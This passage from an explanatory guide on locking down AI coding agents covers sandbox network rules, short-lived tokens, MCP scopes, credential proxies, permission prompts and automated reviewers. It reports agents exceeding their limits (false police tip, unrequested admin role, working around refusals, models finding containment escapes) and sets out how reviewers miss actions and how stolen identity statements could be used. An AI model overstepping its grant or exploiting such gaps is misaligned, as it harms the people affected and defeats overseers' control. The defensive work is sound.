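A filter that permits only page requests and blocks uploads is safer than one that permits everything, but an agent can still leak data through the address of a page it requests. If the address includes a password, whoever runs the site can find the password in the site's logs.

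Reading from the web can be risky too, since a page may contain a prompt injection. By default, Codex's search tool therefore uses an index of stored results instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Giving Codex full access to the machine also removes this protection, because the default then changes to live search.

### When evaluations reached the live internet

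Even AI companies have misjudged what their agents could reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

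Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks evaluators to block internet access by default and to confirm that the block works before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, and the API key stays outside the environment. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying it has no access, so that the instruction still applies if the block fails. Anthropic's computing clusters also block all outbound traffic by default.

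In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further cases, which the company considered much less severe. During evaluations and internal use, Claude could reach live websites and submit forms on them. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency involved.

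The best-documented case took place on July 18. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission.

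That tip had little practical effect, but only because the site's spam filter caught it. If the task required the site, a domain allow list would not have helped much, because the form was on the same site as the pages. Saved copies of the pages would have let the model practise without sending anything to the police.

Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Europa Press (2026) reports in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

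OpenAI made a similar change to training after a security breach in the summer of 2026. It separated its riskier workloads from the internet and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this was meant to stop one compromised workload from exposing the wider network. In October, OpenAI replaced the live internet with a stored version of the web for its most advanced models in training, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026).

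OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safety measures from training to release. Frontier training has no live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The automatic stop is necessary because isolation can fail. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

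The shop does not face the same level of risk from a released model as OpenAI does from models in training. Those models may not have finished their safety training, and OpenAI deliberately tests their limits. But blocking the internet hardly inconveniences the shop, because fixing a front-end test rarely requires a live website.

### The shop's environment and network rules

The shop should run the agent on a disposable machine in development, which it creates for each run and deletes afterwards.

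| Place | What the agent gets | Who or what does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The front-end project, installed libraries and a test database with invented customers | A setup script from the main branch installs the libraries, then removes the registry token |
| Staging | No account, data or secrets | A pipeline job deploys code after a developer has merged it |
| Production | No account, data or secrets, and no network route | A pipeline job deploys code after a required reviewer approves |
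| Backups | No account | A separate backup account makes and keeps the copies |

The shop moves the staging password from the project folder to the staging environment's secrets. It should also replace the password, since old copies may remain in the repository's history or on developers' laptops.

The network rules are short:

| Software | Permitted connections |
|---|---|
| Setup script | The company's internal package registry |
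| Commands that the agent runs, including tests | The disposable machine itself |
| Harness | The model's API and the front-end repository |
| Test jobs in the pipeline | The front-end repository and the internal package registry |

The agent's commands need to connect to their own machine because front-end tests often start a small web server there and load pages from it. In Codex, the shop would turn on both network access and the domain filter, with "localhost" (the machine itself) as the only allowed destination. Tests can't reach the payments service, so those that depend on it use a substitute that returns fixed answers.

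The harness runs outside the sandbox and pushes the finished repair, so the commands don't need a connection to the code-hosting service or a credential for it. Keeping credentials away from the commands matters even inside a container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

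Pipeline jobs need their own network rule, which is easy to overlook. After a push, the agent's edited tests run again on a different machine, where the disposable machine's rules do not apply. GitHub's standard machines can connect to the whole internet, so the shop needs machines whose outbound traffic it can restrict. The job should download the code and libraries, then turn off the network before running the tests.

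At the start of each run, the harness should use an ordinary command to try to contact an outside address the company controls. If the connection succeeds, the harness should stop the run and alert the account's owner. The pipeline's test job should perform the same check just before the tests begin.

The agent could still leak anything it can read through the pull request, and any network rule that prevented this would also block the repair. The shop limits the exposure by giving the agent only front-end code and made-up customer data.

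## Issuing credentials that are narrow and short-lived

The test-fixing agent's commands run without a credential for the code-hosting service, but the harness needs one to push each repair. A bug in the harness or a careless log entry could expose that credential, and the damage would depend on what it permits and how long it stays valid.

### The parts of a token

A token is a string that a program sends with each request to show that it is authorised. In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the token, and a resource server, which holds the data, decides whether to accept it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, the resource server also applies its own policy, so it can refuse a request even when the token is valid.

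The token for the test-fixing agent should settle five things:

| Part | Usual name in a signed token | Value for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | iss | The code-hosting service |
| Who it stands for | sub | The agent's app |
| Which service accepts it | aud (audience) | The code-hosting service |
| What it permits | scope | Write access to code and pull requests in the front-end repository |
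| When it expires | exp | One hour after issue |

Some tokens contain their permissions, their expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The receiving service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, so an agent that changed the expiry time would invalidate the token. Other tokens are random strings, and the service has to look up what each one permits.

A token's audience, the service it is intended for, matters when an agent connects to many services. If the agent sends the same general token to all of them, any of them can copy it and use it at the others. A token that names one service as its audience won't work at the others, provided that they check the audience.

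Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, as Sharma and colleagues explain. The service cannot tell the agent from a thief. Some services accept tokens bound to a private key on the client's machine. Each request must then include a fresh signature made with that key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. Binding doesn't help if the thief can run programs on the machine and use the key there.

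### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

An OAuth scope specifies a kind of operation, such as a bank transfer, but not the amount or the recipient. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, every hostile call that changed only the amount or the recipient would have passed a scope check.

The bank could define narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", but covering 10 bands of amounts and 1,000 possible recipients would take 10,000 scopes, and each would still permit any amount within its band. Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent with a $500 limit is not entitled to pay $499 when the user said $100.

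Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let the client send a structured description of what it wants to do. For a payment of $100 to Bob, the description might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment",
  "actions": ["transfer"],
  "amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "100.00"},
  "recipient": "Bob's account number"
}
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the description may contain, and each service defines its own types. The authorisation server shows the user the amount and recipient. If the user approves, the server attaches the description to the token, and the bank compares that description with the transfer the agent requests. The bank must also limit the approval to one transfer. Otherwise, the agent could send Bob $100 several times before the token expires.

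Sharma and colleagues object that the user still has to approve each call separately. The client also has to know the amount when it asks. For "pay a quarter of my card balance", it must first look up the balance and then ask the user to approve a figure, which is the interruption that PAuth is meant to avoid. Rich Authorization Requests work best for a few important actions with known details. Like PAuth, they would be of little use to the test-fixing agent.

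### A token without a stored key

A program traditionally proves its identity with a long-lived key in a file. Anyone who copies the file can impersonate the program until someone cancels the key. With workload identity, the platform that runs the program confirms its identity, so the program doesn't need its own key.

The shop's agent runs on a disposable cloud machine. Its harness can obtain a token as follows:

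1. The harness asks the cloud platform for a signed statement of the machine's identity. The statement names the agent's service account, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
2. The harness sends the statement to a token broker, a small service that the company runs on a separate machine.
3. The broker verifies the signature with the platform's public key and checks the other details. It also looks up what this service account may have.
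4. The broker asks GitHub for an installation token limited to the front-end repository, with write access to code and pull requests.
5. GitHub returns a token that expires in an hour, and the broker passes it to the harness.

GitHub requires the broker to sign its request in step 4 with the app's private key, so the company still has to store one key. It can keep that key in a key-management service that signs requests but never releases the key. The large cloud providers don't require a stored key, because they can accept an identity statement directly from another platform and return a temporary credential.

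The platform gives the statement to the machine, so any program on that machine may be able to request it, including tests the agent has edited. Cloud machines usually get such statements from a special network address. Unless the shop's network rules block the agent's commands from reaching that address, a hijacked agent could get a statement and use it to ask the broker for a token itself.

The receiving service also has to check enough of the details in the identity statement. GitHub can issue a statement to each pipeline job, naming the repository and the branch or environment. Suppose the shop's cloud account gives deployment rights to any job from the front-end repository. The agent can then push an edited test to a "test-fix/" branch, and if the test job may request an identity statement, the test can exchange it for a deployment credential. A rule that accepts only jobs in the production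 environment prevents this. A rule that accepts any statement signed by GitHub is even looser, and could admit jobs in strangers' repositories.

### Token exchange for a user and an agent

The broker's token identifies the agent but not a user. That works for nightly repairs, but suppose a contractor uses the staff chat to ask the agent to fix the test described in ticket 212. The contractor is allowed to see only some of the tickets in the company's issue tracker, so the agent should read the ticket with the contractor's permissions.

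OAuth Token Exchange, which RFC 8693 defines, can produce a token that identifies both:

1. The chat application sends the harness a token that stands for the contractor.
2. The harness sends this token to the authorisation server, together with a second token that proves the agent's own identity. It names the issue tracker as the audience and asks for the scope "read tickets".
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this contractor.
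4. It issues a new, short-lived token. The "sub" field names the contractor, and a field called "act", for actor, names the agent.
5. The issue tracker applies the contractor's limits and records both names in its log.

The standard provides the format but leaves the policy to the authorisation server. The company has to configure the server to grant only what the user, the agent and the task all allow. It also has to make the server include the actor in the new token, because the standard also permits impersonation, where the token names only the user and the log would not show the agent.

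If the agent hands the job to a sub-agent, a second token exchange can name the sub-agent as the current actor, with the first agent nested inside that entry. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed only for logging, and services must not base access decisions on them. A sub-agent's token is therefore narrower than its parent's only if the authorisation server removes scopes during the exchange.

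Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where information came from. Token exchange supplies only the record of authority, so if ticket 212 contains a hostile instruction, the agent's next request will still carry a correct token with both names.

### Starting with few scopes in MCP

The scopes an MCP server requires may not be clear until an agent tries a tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification addresses this by having servers name the scopes a request needs. Its authorisation rules are optional and apply to servers that an agent reaches over HTTP.

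In the current draft of the Model Context Protocol specification, the process works as follows:

1. The agent's software, called the client, contacts a server without a token. The server replies with error 401 and should name the scopes needed.
2. The client requests those scopes. If the server named none, the client requests the server's published list, which should contain only what basic functions require.
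3. Later, the agent calls a tool that needs more. The server replies with error 403 and names all the scopes for that operation at once.
4. The client requests a new token for the scopes it asked for before plus the new ones.
5. It retries the call a few times at most, then treats the refusal as final.

WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* quotes MCP guidance that the first set of permissions should cover only low-risk reading and discovery. An agent that reads and updates tickets would start with "read tickets" and request "edit tickets" only when it has a change to make.

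WunderGraph, which makes software for managing APIs, found that this could go wrong if the client replaced its old scopes. A client with "read" would request "write", lose "read", request "read" again and lose "write", without end. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version tells clients to keep the scopes they requested earlier. If S is the set a client has requested so far and C is the set the server has just named, the next request is

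S′ = S ∪ C

This ends the loop, but the set of scopes can only grow. An agent that edits a ticket in the morning can still edit tickets in the afternoon, when it only needs to read them. The company can limit this growth by starting each task in a new session with the original scopes.

An agent can also gain scopes without anyone having just approved them. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that the MCP process does not check how recently a person logged in. A company that wants someone present before an agent gains write access must build that requirement into its authorisation server. The draft allows clients that act on their own behalf to stop at the first refusal, which is the better choice for the shop's unattended runs.

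The draft is stricter about where tokens may go. The client must name the intended server whenever it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A server also must not pass the client's token to another service. For example, a ticket server that needs data from the code host must get a separate token.

Long tasks can involve another credential, the refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Limiting an access token to an hour offers little protection if a thief can also take a refresh token that lasts 90 days. The draft lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue one. According to the Model Context Protocol's *2207 oidc refresh token guidance*, the server may apply extra checks first, because clients describe themselves when they register and a malicious one could claim to need long-lived access.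 The test-fixing agent doesn't need a refresh token, since its harness can get a new token from the broker.

### Where to keep the secret

Some services offer only long-lived keys. The company then has to decide how the agent will use a key without losing it.

| Where the secret is | What this prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's environment | Developers don't have to write the secret into the code, where it would stay in the repository's history | Any command the agent runs may read the secret and send it elsewhere |
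| In a vault the agent can query | Only approved identities get the secret, and the vault logs each retrieval | The agent has the secret after retrieving it and can leak it |
| In a proxy that attaches it to requests | The agent never has the secret, so it cannot print it or send it to an attacker | The agent can misuse the access, and an intruder can attack the proxy |

A program's environment is the set of named values, called environment variables, that the operating system passes to it at startup. Child processes normally inherit these variables, so a test that prints them can put a key in the log. The MCP draft specifies that local servers, which run as programs on the user's machine, should take their credentials from the environment. The harness should therefore start each local server with only the variables it needs and keep those variables out of the shell tool's environment.

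A vault is a service that stores secrets and checks who is asking for them. The company can replace a key once, in the vault, instead of finding every copy, and some vaults create a temporary database password for each request. But the agent has to log in to the vault, and if it uses a stored password, the company still has to protect that password. Workload identity avoids this by letting the agent log in without one.

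With a proxy, the agent's program sends a request containing a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request. *Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026) describes such a system in Kody, a product that holds credentials for agents. In its main example, an agent posts release notes to one channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent's code refers to the Slack token by name, and Kody inserts the value if the request is going to an approved host over an encrypted connection. Kody will not send a credential that has no approved hosts. Only a person can change the list of approved hosts, so a hijacked agent cannot add an attacker's server.

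Kody also controls which part of a request may contain the secret. By default, it allows the secret only in the headers, the fields at the start of a web request that carry technical details such as credentials. A key in the web address could end up in a server's logs. Replacing placeholders in the body of a request is risky when the agent copies other people's text. An attacker could write the placeholder's name in a bug report, and if the agent quoted the report in a comment, the proxy would insert the key into the published comment. For code that copies such text, Dodds recommends a setting that fills in placeholders only in headers, even when the credential permits other places.

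By default, any package of code in the organisation can use a Kody credential without seeing its value. Dodds suggests limiting valuable keys to named packages, so that a script the agent has just written cannot use them.

None of this narrows what the Slack token permits. Slack accepts the token for every channel the bot has joined, so the agent can still post the release notes, or something more harmful, in the wrong one. A stricter proxy could attach the token only to requests that name the right channel, but it would need to read the contents of every request, and someone would have to write and maintain such rules for every service. Removing the bot from the other channels is simpler.

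The shop's harness already works much like a proxy for the GitHub token, so a hijacked agent cannot steal the token, but it can still get the harness to push a malicious repair.

### An exposure sum

To compare credentials, a company can multiply the number of repositories a token reaches by the hours it lasts:

Exposure = repositories × hours

| Token | Calculation | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
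| 90 days, 40 repositories | 90 × 24 × 40 | 86,400 |
| 90 days, one repository | 90 × 24 × 1 | 2,160 |
| One hour, 40 repositories | 1 × 40 | 40 |
| One hour, one repository | 1 × 1 | 1 |

Narrowing the first token to one repository divides its exposure by 40, and shortening its lifetime to an hour divides it by 2,160. If the harness cancels the token after a 20-minute repair, the exposure falls to a third of a repository-hour.

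The sum measures the reach of one stolen token and holds only if the thief cannot get another. An attacker who controls the harness can request a new token every hour. Over 90 days of continuous running, hourly tokens for one repository add up to 2,160 repository-hours, the same as a single 90-day token. Short lifetimes therefore limit the damage from a stolen token much more than the damage from an intruder who stays on the machine that renews it.

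The calculation also treats all hours and repositories as equal. A thief can copy a repository in minutes and keep the copy after the token expires, so the first hour of access may matter more than the next thousand. An hour of access to the payments repository could do more harm than a month of access to public documentation. The calculation also ignores whether a token permits reading or deleting, and whether it is stored in a developer's chat history or a guarded proxy. The company could add weights for these differences, but most of the weights would be guesses. The calculation is most useful for comparing two tokens that permit the same actions in similar repositories.

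### Revocation and rotation

Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires. Rotating it means replacing it with a new one, on a schedule or after a leak.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. If the service looks up a token each time it is used, it can refuse a revoked one immediately. If it only verifies a signature and an expiry time, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires, unless it also checks a list of revoked tokens. A short lifetime limits how long a revoked token can keep working. Cancelling a refresh token stops renewals but may leave the latest access token valid until it expires.

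The order of steps matters as well. If the shop revokes the agent's current token first, the harness can simply ask the broker for another. The shop should proceed as follows:

1. Tell the broker to refuse the agent's service account.
2. Stop the harness.
3. Revoke the current token, or suspend the app's installation on GitHub.
4. Replace the app's private key if it might have leaked.

To rotate a key on schedule, the shop creates a new key, switches the broker to it, confirms that a repair still works and then deletes the old key. People often forget the last step, which leaves two working keys. After a leak, the shop should delete the old key at once, even if repairs stop for a while. It also has to remove the intruder before issuing a new key, because an attacker who still controls the machine where the new key arrives will get that key too.

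### The Binance theft of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance and used one of the company's internal AI tools along the way. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance's account of what happened:

1. In September, a software engineer downloaded a malicious code repository as an assignment for a fake job interview, and the attackers gained access to the engineer's work computer.
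2. On October 20, they used that computer to access an internal AI tool and compromise the machines of two engineers on the wallet team.
3. On one of those machines, they found a token with permission to deploy containers.
4. On October 29, they logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran the script that started the theft.

The published accounts establish only that the AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others. They do not explain what permissions the tool had, whether it could run commands on those machines or whose credentials it used. The deployment token was on an engineer's computer, and neither Muncaster nor The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the AI tool could use the token or reach the wallets. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and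 its access controls.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. He attributed the rest to familiar methods, including reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission".

The attackers used the deployment credentials nine days after they took over the wallet engineers' machines. A one-hour token copied on the first day would have expired by then, but they may have been able to copy a newer one. They also used the credentials from a different computer. A token bound to a key on the first engineer's machine would have failed there, although the attackers might have deployed from that machine instead. A narrower permission or a second person's approval for each deployment would have been harder to get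 around.

Rotating credentials had already failed to keep the attackers out. In June, the engineer whose credentials they later stole had downloaded a malicious version of a package manager. Binance noticed and replaced the engineer's computer and credentials. But the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets, and in October they reached the same engineer through a colleague.

Revocation was slow once the theft began. According to The Korea Times, Binance had to build new procedures to revoke authorisations, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. These authorisations seem to have been permissions over the wallets, not access tokens. The attackers needed only four minutes to move 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets.

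## Handling requests that go beyond the grant

Even a carefully drafted grant sometimes leaves out something a repair needs. When the test-fixing agent makes a call outside its grant, the harness can refuse the call, refer it to a person or an automated reviewer, or open a temporary grant for the current step only.

### Which response suits which request

| Response | Requests it suits | Main weakness |
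|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Actions the company never wants, actions nobody can undo, and any request that arrives when nobody is available to judge it | Legitimate work stops, and the agent may try another route |
| Ask a person | Rare, serious requests that depend on something the person knows | People stop reading when there are many prompts |
| Ask an automated reviewer | Frequent requests whose limits the company has written down | The reviewer may mistake a vague instruction for permission |
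| Grant temporarily | Needs that the company can foresee but that last for only one step | Someone has to write the grant and its closing condition in advance |

How easily someone can undo an action is a useful guide. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blocking permanent deletion but allowing the agent to move files to the trash. It also recommends allowing read-only inspection, asking about changes to production, and blocking force-pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. Familiarity is another guide. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

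A company can combine these responses. A person or a reviewer decides whether to give the agent the extra access, and a temporary grant limits how long the agent keeps it.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

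The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the requests, because a careful user also approves most requests if most of them are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. One user reads them all and refuses the 20 dangerous ones, plus 50 harmless ones for work they don't want. Another refuses 70 at random without reading any. Both users approve 93% of the requests, but the second stops only one or two of the dangerous ones.

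To distinguish these users, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous. In a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic therefore replaced the command shown in one permission prompt, partway through each session, with a clearly dangerous one. The testers worked in a prepared environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

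This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, although it may exaggerate the problem. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the reviewer that did better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the drop over a session comes from comparing different people. Users do push back on some decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

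Requests are hard to review partly because prompts don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A prompt that described the effect, such as "delete 214 files in the image folder", would give the user something to judge.

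### How practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people read less carefully than they think.

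Respondents based their decisions on the type of access and on whether it fitted the task:

| Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing when the scope has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less willing when the request does not match the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
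| Would never grant administrator access | 56.1% |

Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a preference. One interviewee, three hours from a deadline, described reading nothing and shipping whatever worked. A permission system that learned from that person's clicks would approve everything.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee believed Codex had found a workaround but couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to that one command or to any use of the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean. When the shop's harness refuses a request for payment code, its error message should therefore forbid the goal as well as the command: "You may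 not obtain payment code by any route. Report this test as blocked."

### Rules that users write themselves

People who tire of answering prompts could instead decide in advance what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

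Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

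| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, with the participant judging the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

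The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when prompted. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

Yan's results don't explain why rule writers approved more at the prompt. Part of the difference may be due to selection, since people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. The results are still a reason not to count an ask rule as protection. The shop's deny entries are different because they block a request without asking someone who may be tired or hurried.

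### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

The other way to reduce prompts is to let a model answer them. In the mode that Anthropic calls auto mode, Claude Code handles each tool call as follows:

1. It runs read-only tools, file edits inside the project, and calls that match a sufficiently narrow allow rule.
2. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
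3. If that decision is to block, the classifier examines the same call again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.
4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the refusal.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

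The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results for prompt injections before the agent reads them.

The default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion, production deployments and changes to the agent's own permissions. In one internal case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the call.

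OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that judges requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent replaces the human reviewer but the sandbox's limits stay the same. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. As with human approvals, that percentage does not show whether the reviewer is careless.

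### How often reviewers miss

In March 2026, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier allowed 17% of them, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. With just 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It sometimes treated a remark such as "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push. The quick first decision alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

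Newer tests give very different figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on development and operations tasks and counted how often its reviewer approved a change to something outside the task's scope.

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Actions it should have blocked | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
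| Anthropic, March: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, March: artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August: the dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, November: out-of-scope changes | 24 | 54% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier on Anthropic's behalf by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that an earlier outside test found miss rates as high as 81%, and that 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier.

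The results differ because the tests pose different problems. A command that uploads a password is suspicious from its wording alone. A command that deletes a build file is correct if the file belongs to the user but wrong if it belongs to a colleague, and its wording may be the same in both cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

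### Stating the authorised scope

Yang and colleagues found that reviewers often fail because nobody has told them the limits. In 128 operations tasks, the researchers asked agents to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up build files or delete branches, often in vague terms. For example, a user might ask an agent to remove old files from a range of tickets without saying that only the user's own files should be deleted. The researchers ran every task in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, and compared each change with an answer key.

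The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. A stronger model could not infer a limit it had never received. When Codex's reviewer used a stronger model, the number of out-of-scope actions it missed rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give any detailed verdicts, and the product blocks an action when it gets no such verdict. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

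Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and component, such as only files in development that belong to the user Alex and to the login service. They reran all 128 tasks in each product:

| Product | Tasks with out-of-scope changes | Tasks with the correct result | Authorised actions that the reviewer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 → 0 | 25% → 94% | 37% → about 6% |
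| Codex | 54 → 0 | 34% → 99% | 10% → about 1% |
| Qwen Code | 24 → 0 | 21% → 49% | 31% → 0% |

Qwen Code's result stayed low partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file without permission and left tasks unfinished.

No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in the reruns, so they show that the agents behaved better but are not evidence of better reviewing. To test the reviewers, the researchers resubmitted the original actions with the new sentence attached. The reviewers missed 8%–26% of the 132 actions, down from 67%–92%, and also blocked fewer authorised actions.

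One cause of the remaining misses is that Codex's reviewer can approve actions it rates as poorly authorised. It rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised and medium risk. A company that wants its limits to hold should make the reviewer block any action outside them, however small the likely harm.

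The other cause is missing information. A command to cancel job 4812 does not include the job's owner, so a reviewer that receives only the command cannot apply a rule about ownership. In a common test with several models, reviewers that knew the scope still missed 60% of the wrong job cancellations. Adding earlier tool outputs reduced this to 4%, but Anthropic withholds those outputs from its classifier to protect it from injected text. The harness could avoid this conflict by looking up the owner and passing only that field to the reviewer.

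These are close to the best results a scope statement could produce, because the researchers wrote complete, correct statements from the answer key and the benchmark's tasks were deliberately vague. Nobody tested partial statements or an attacker. Still, a sentence takes little effort to write, and the shop could add this one to every run: "Change only source and test files in the front-end repository, and push only to the test-fix branch created for this run."

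### Temporary grants that close

Sometimes a request outside the grant is legitimate, and the agent needs the access for only a few minutes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a system that opens such access for one step and then removes it. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial access, the extensions it may request, the events that end each extension, and the resources that stay forbidden. At any moment t, the agent can use

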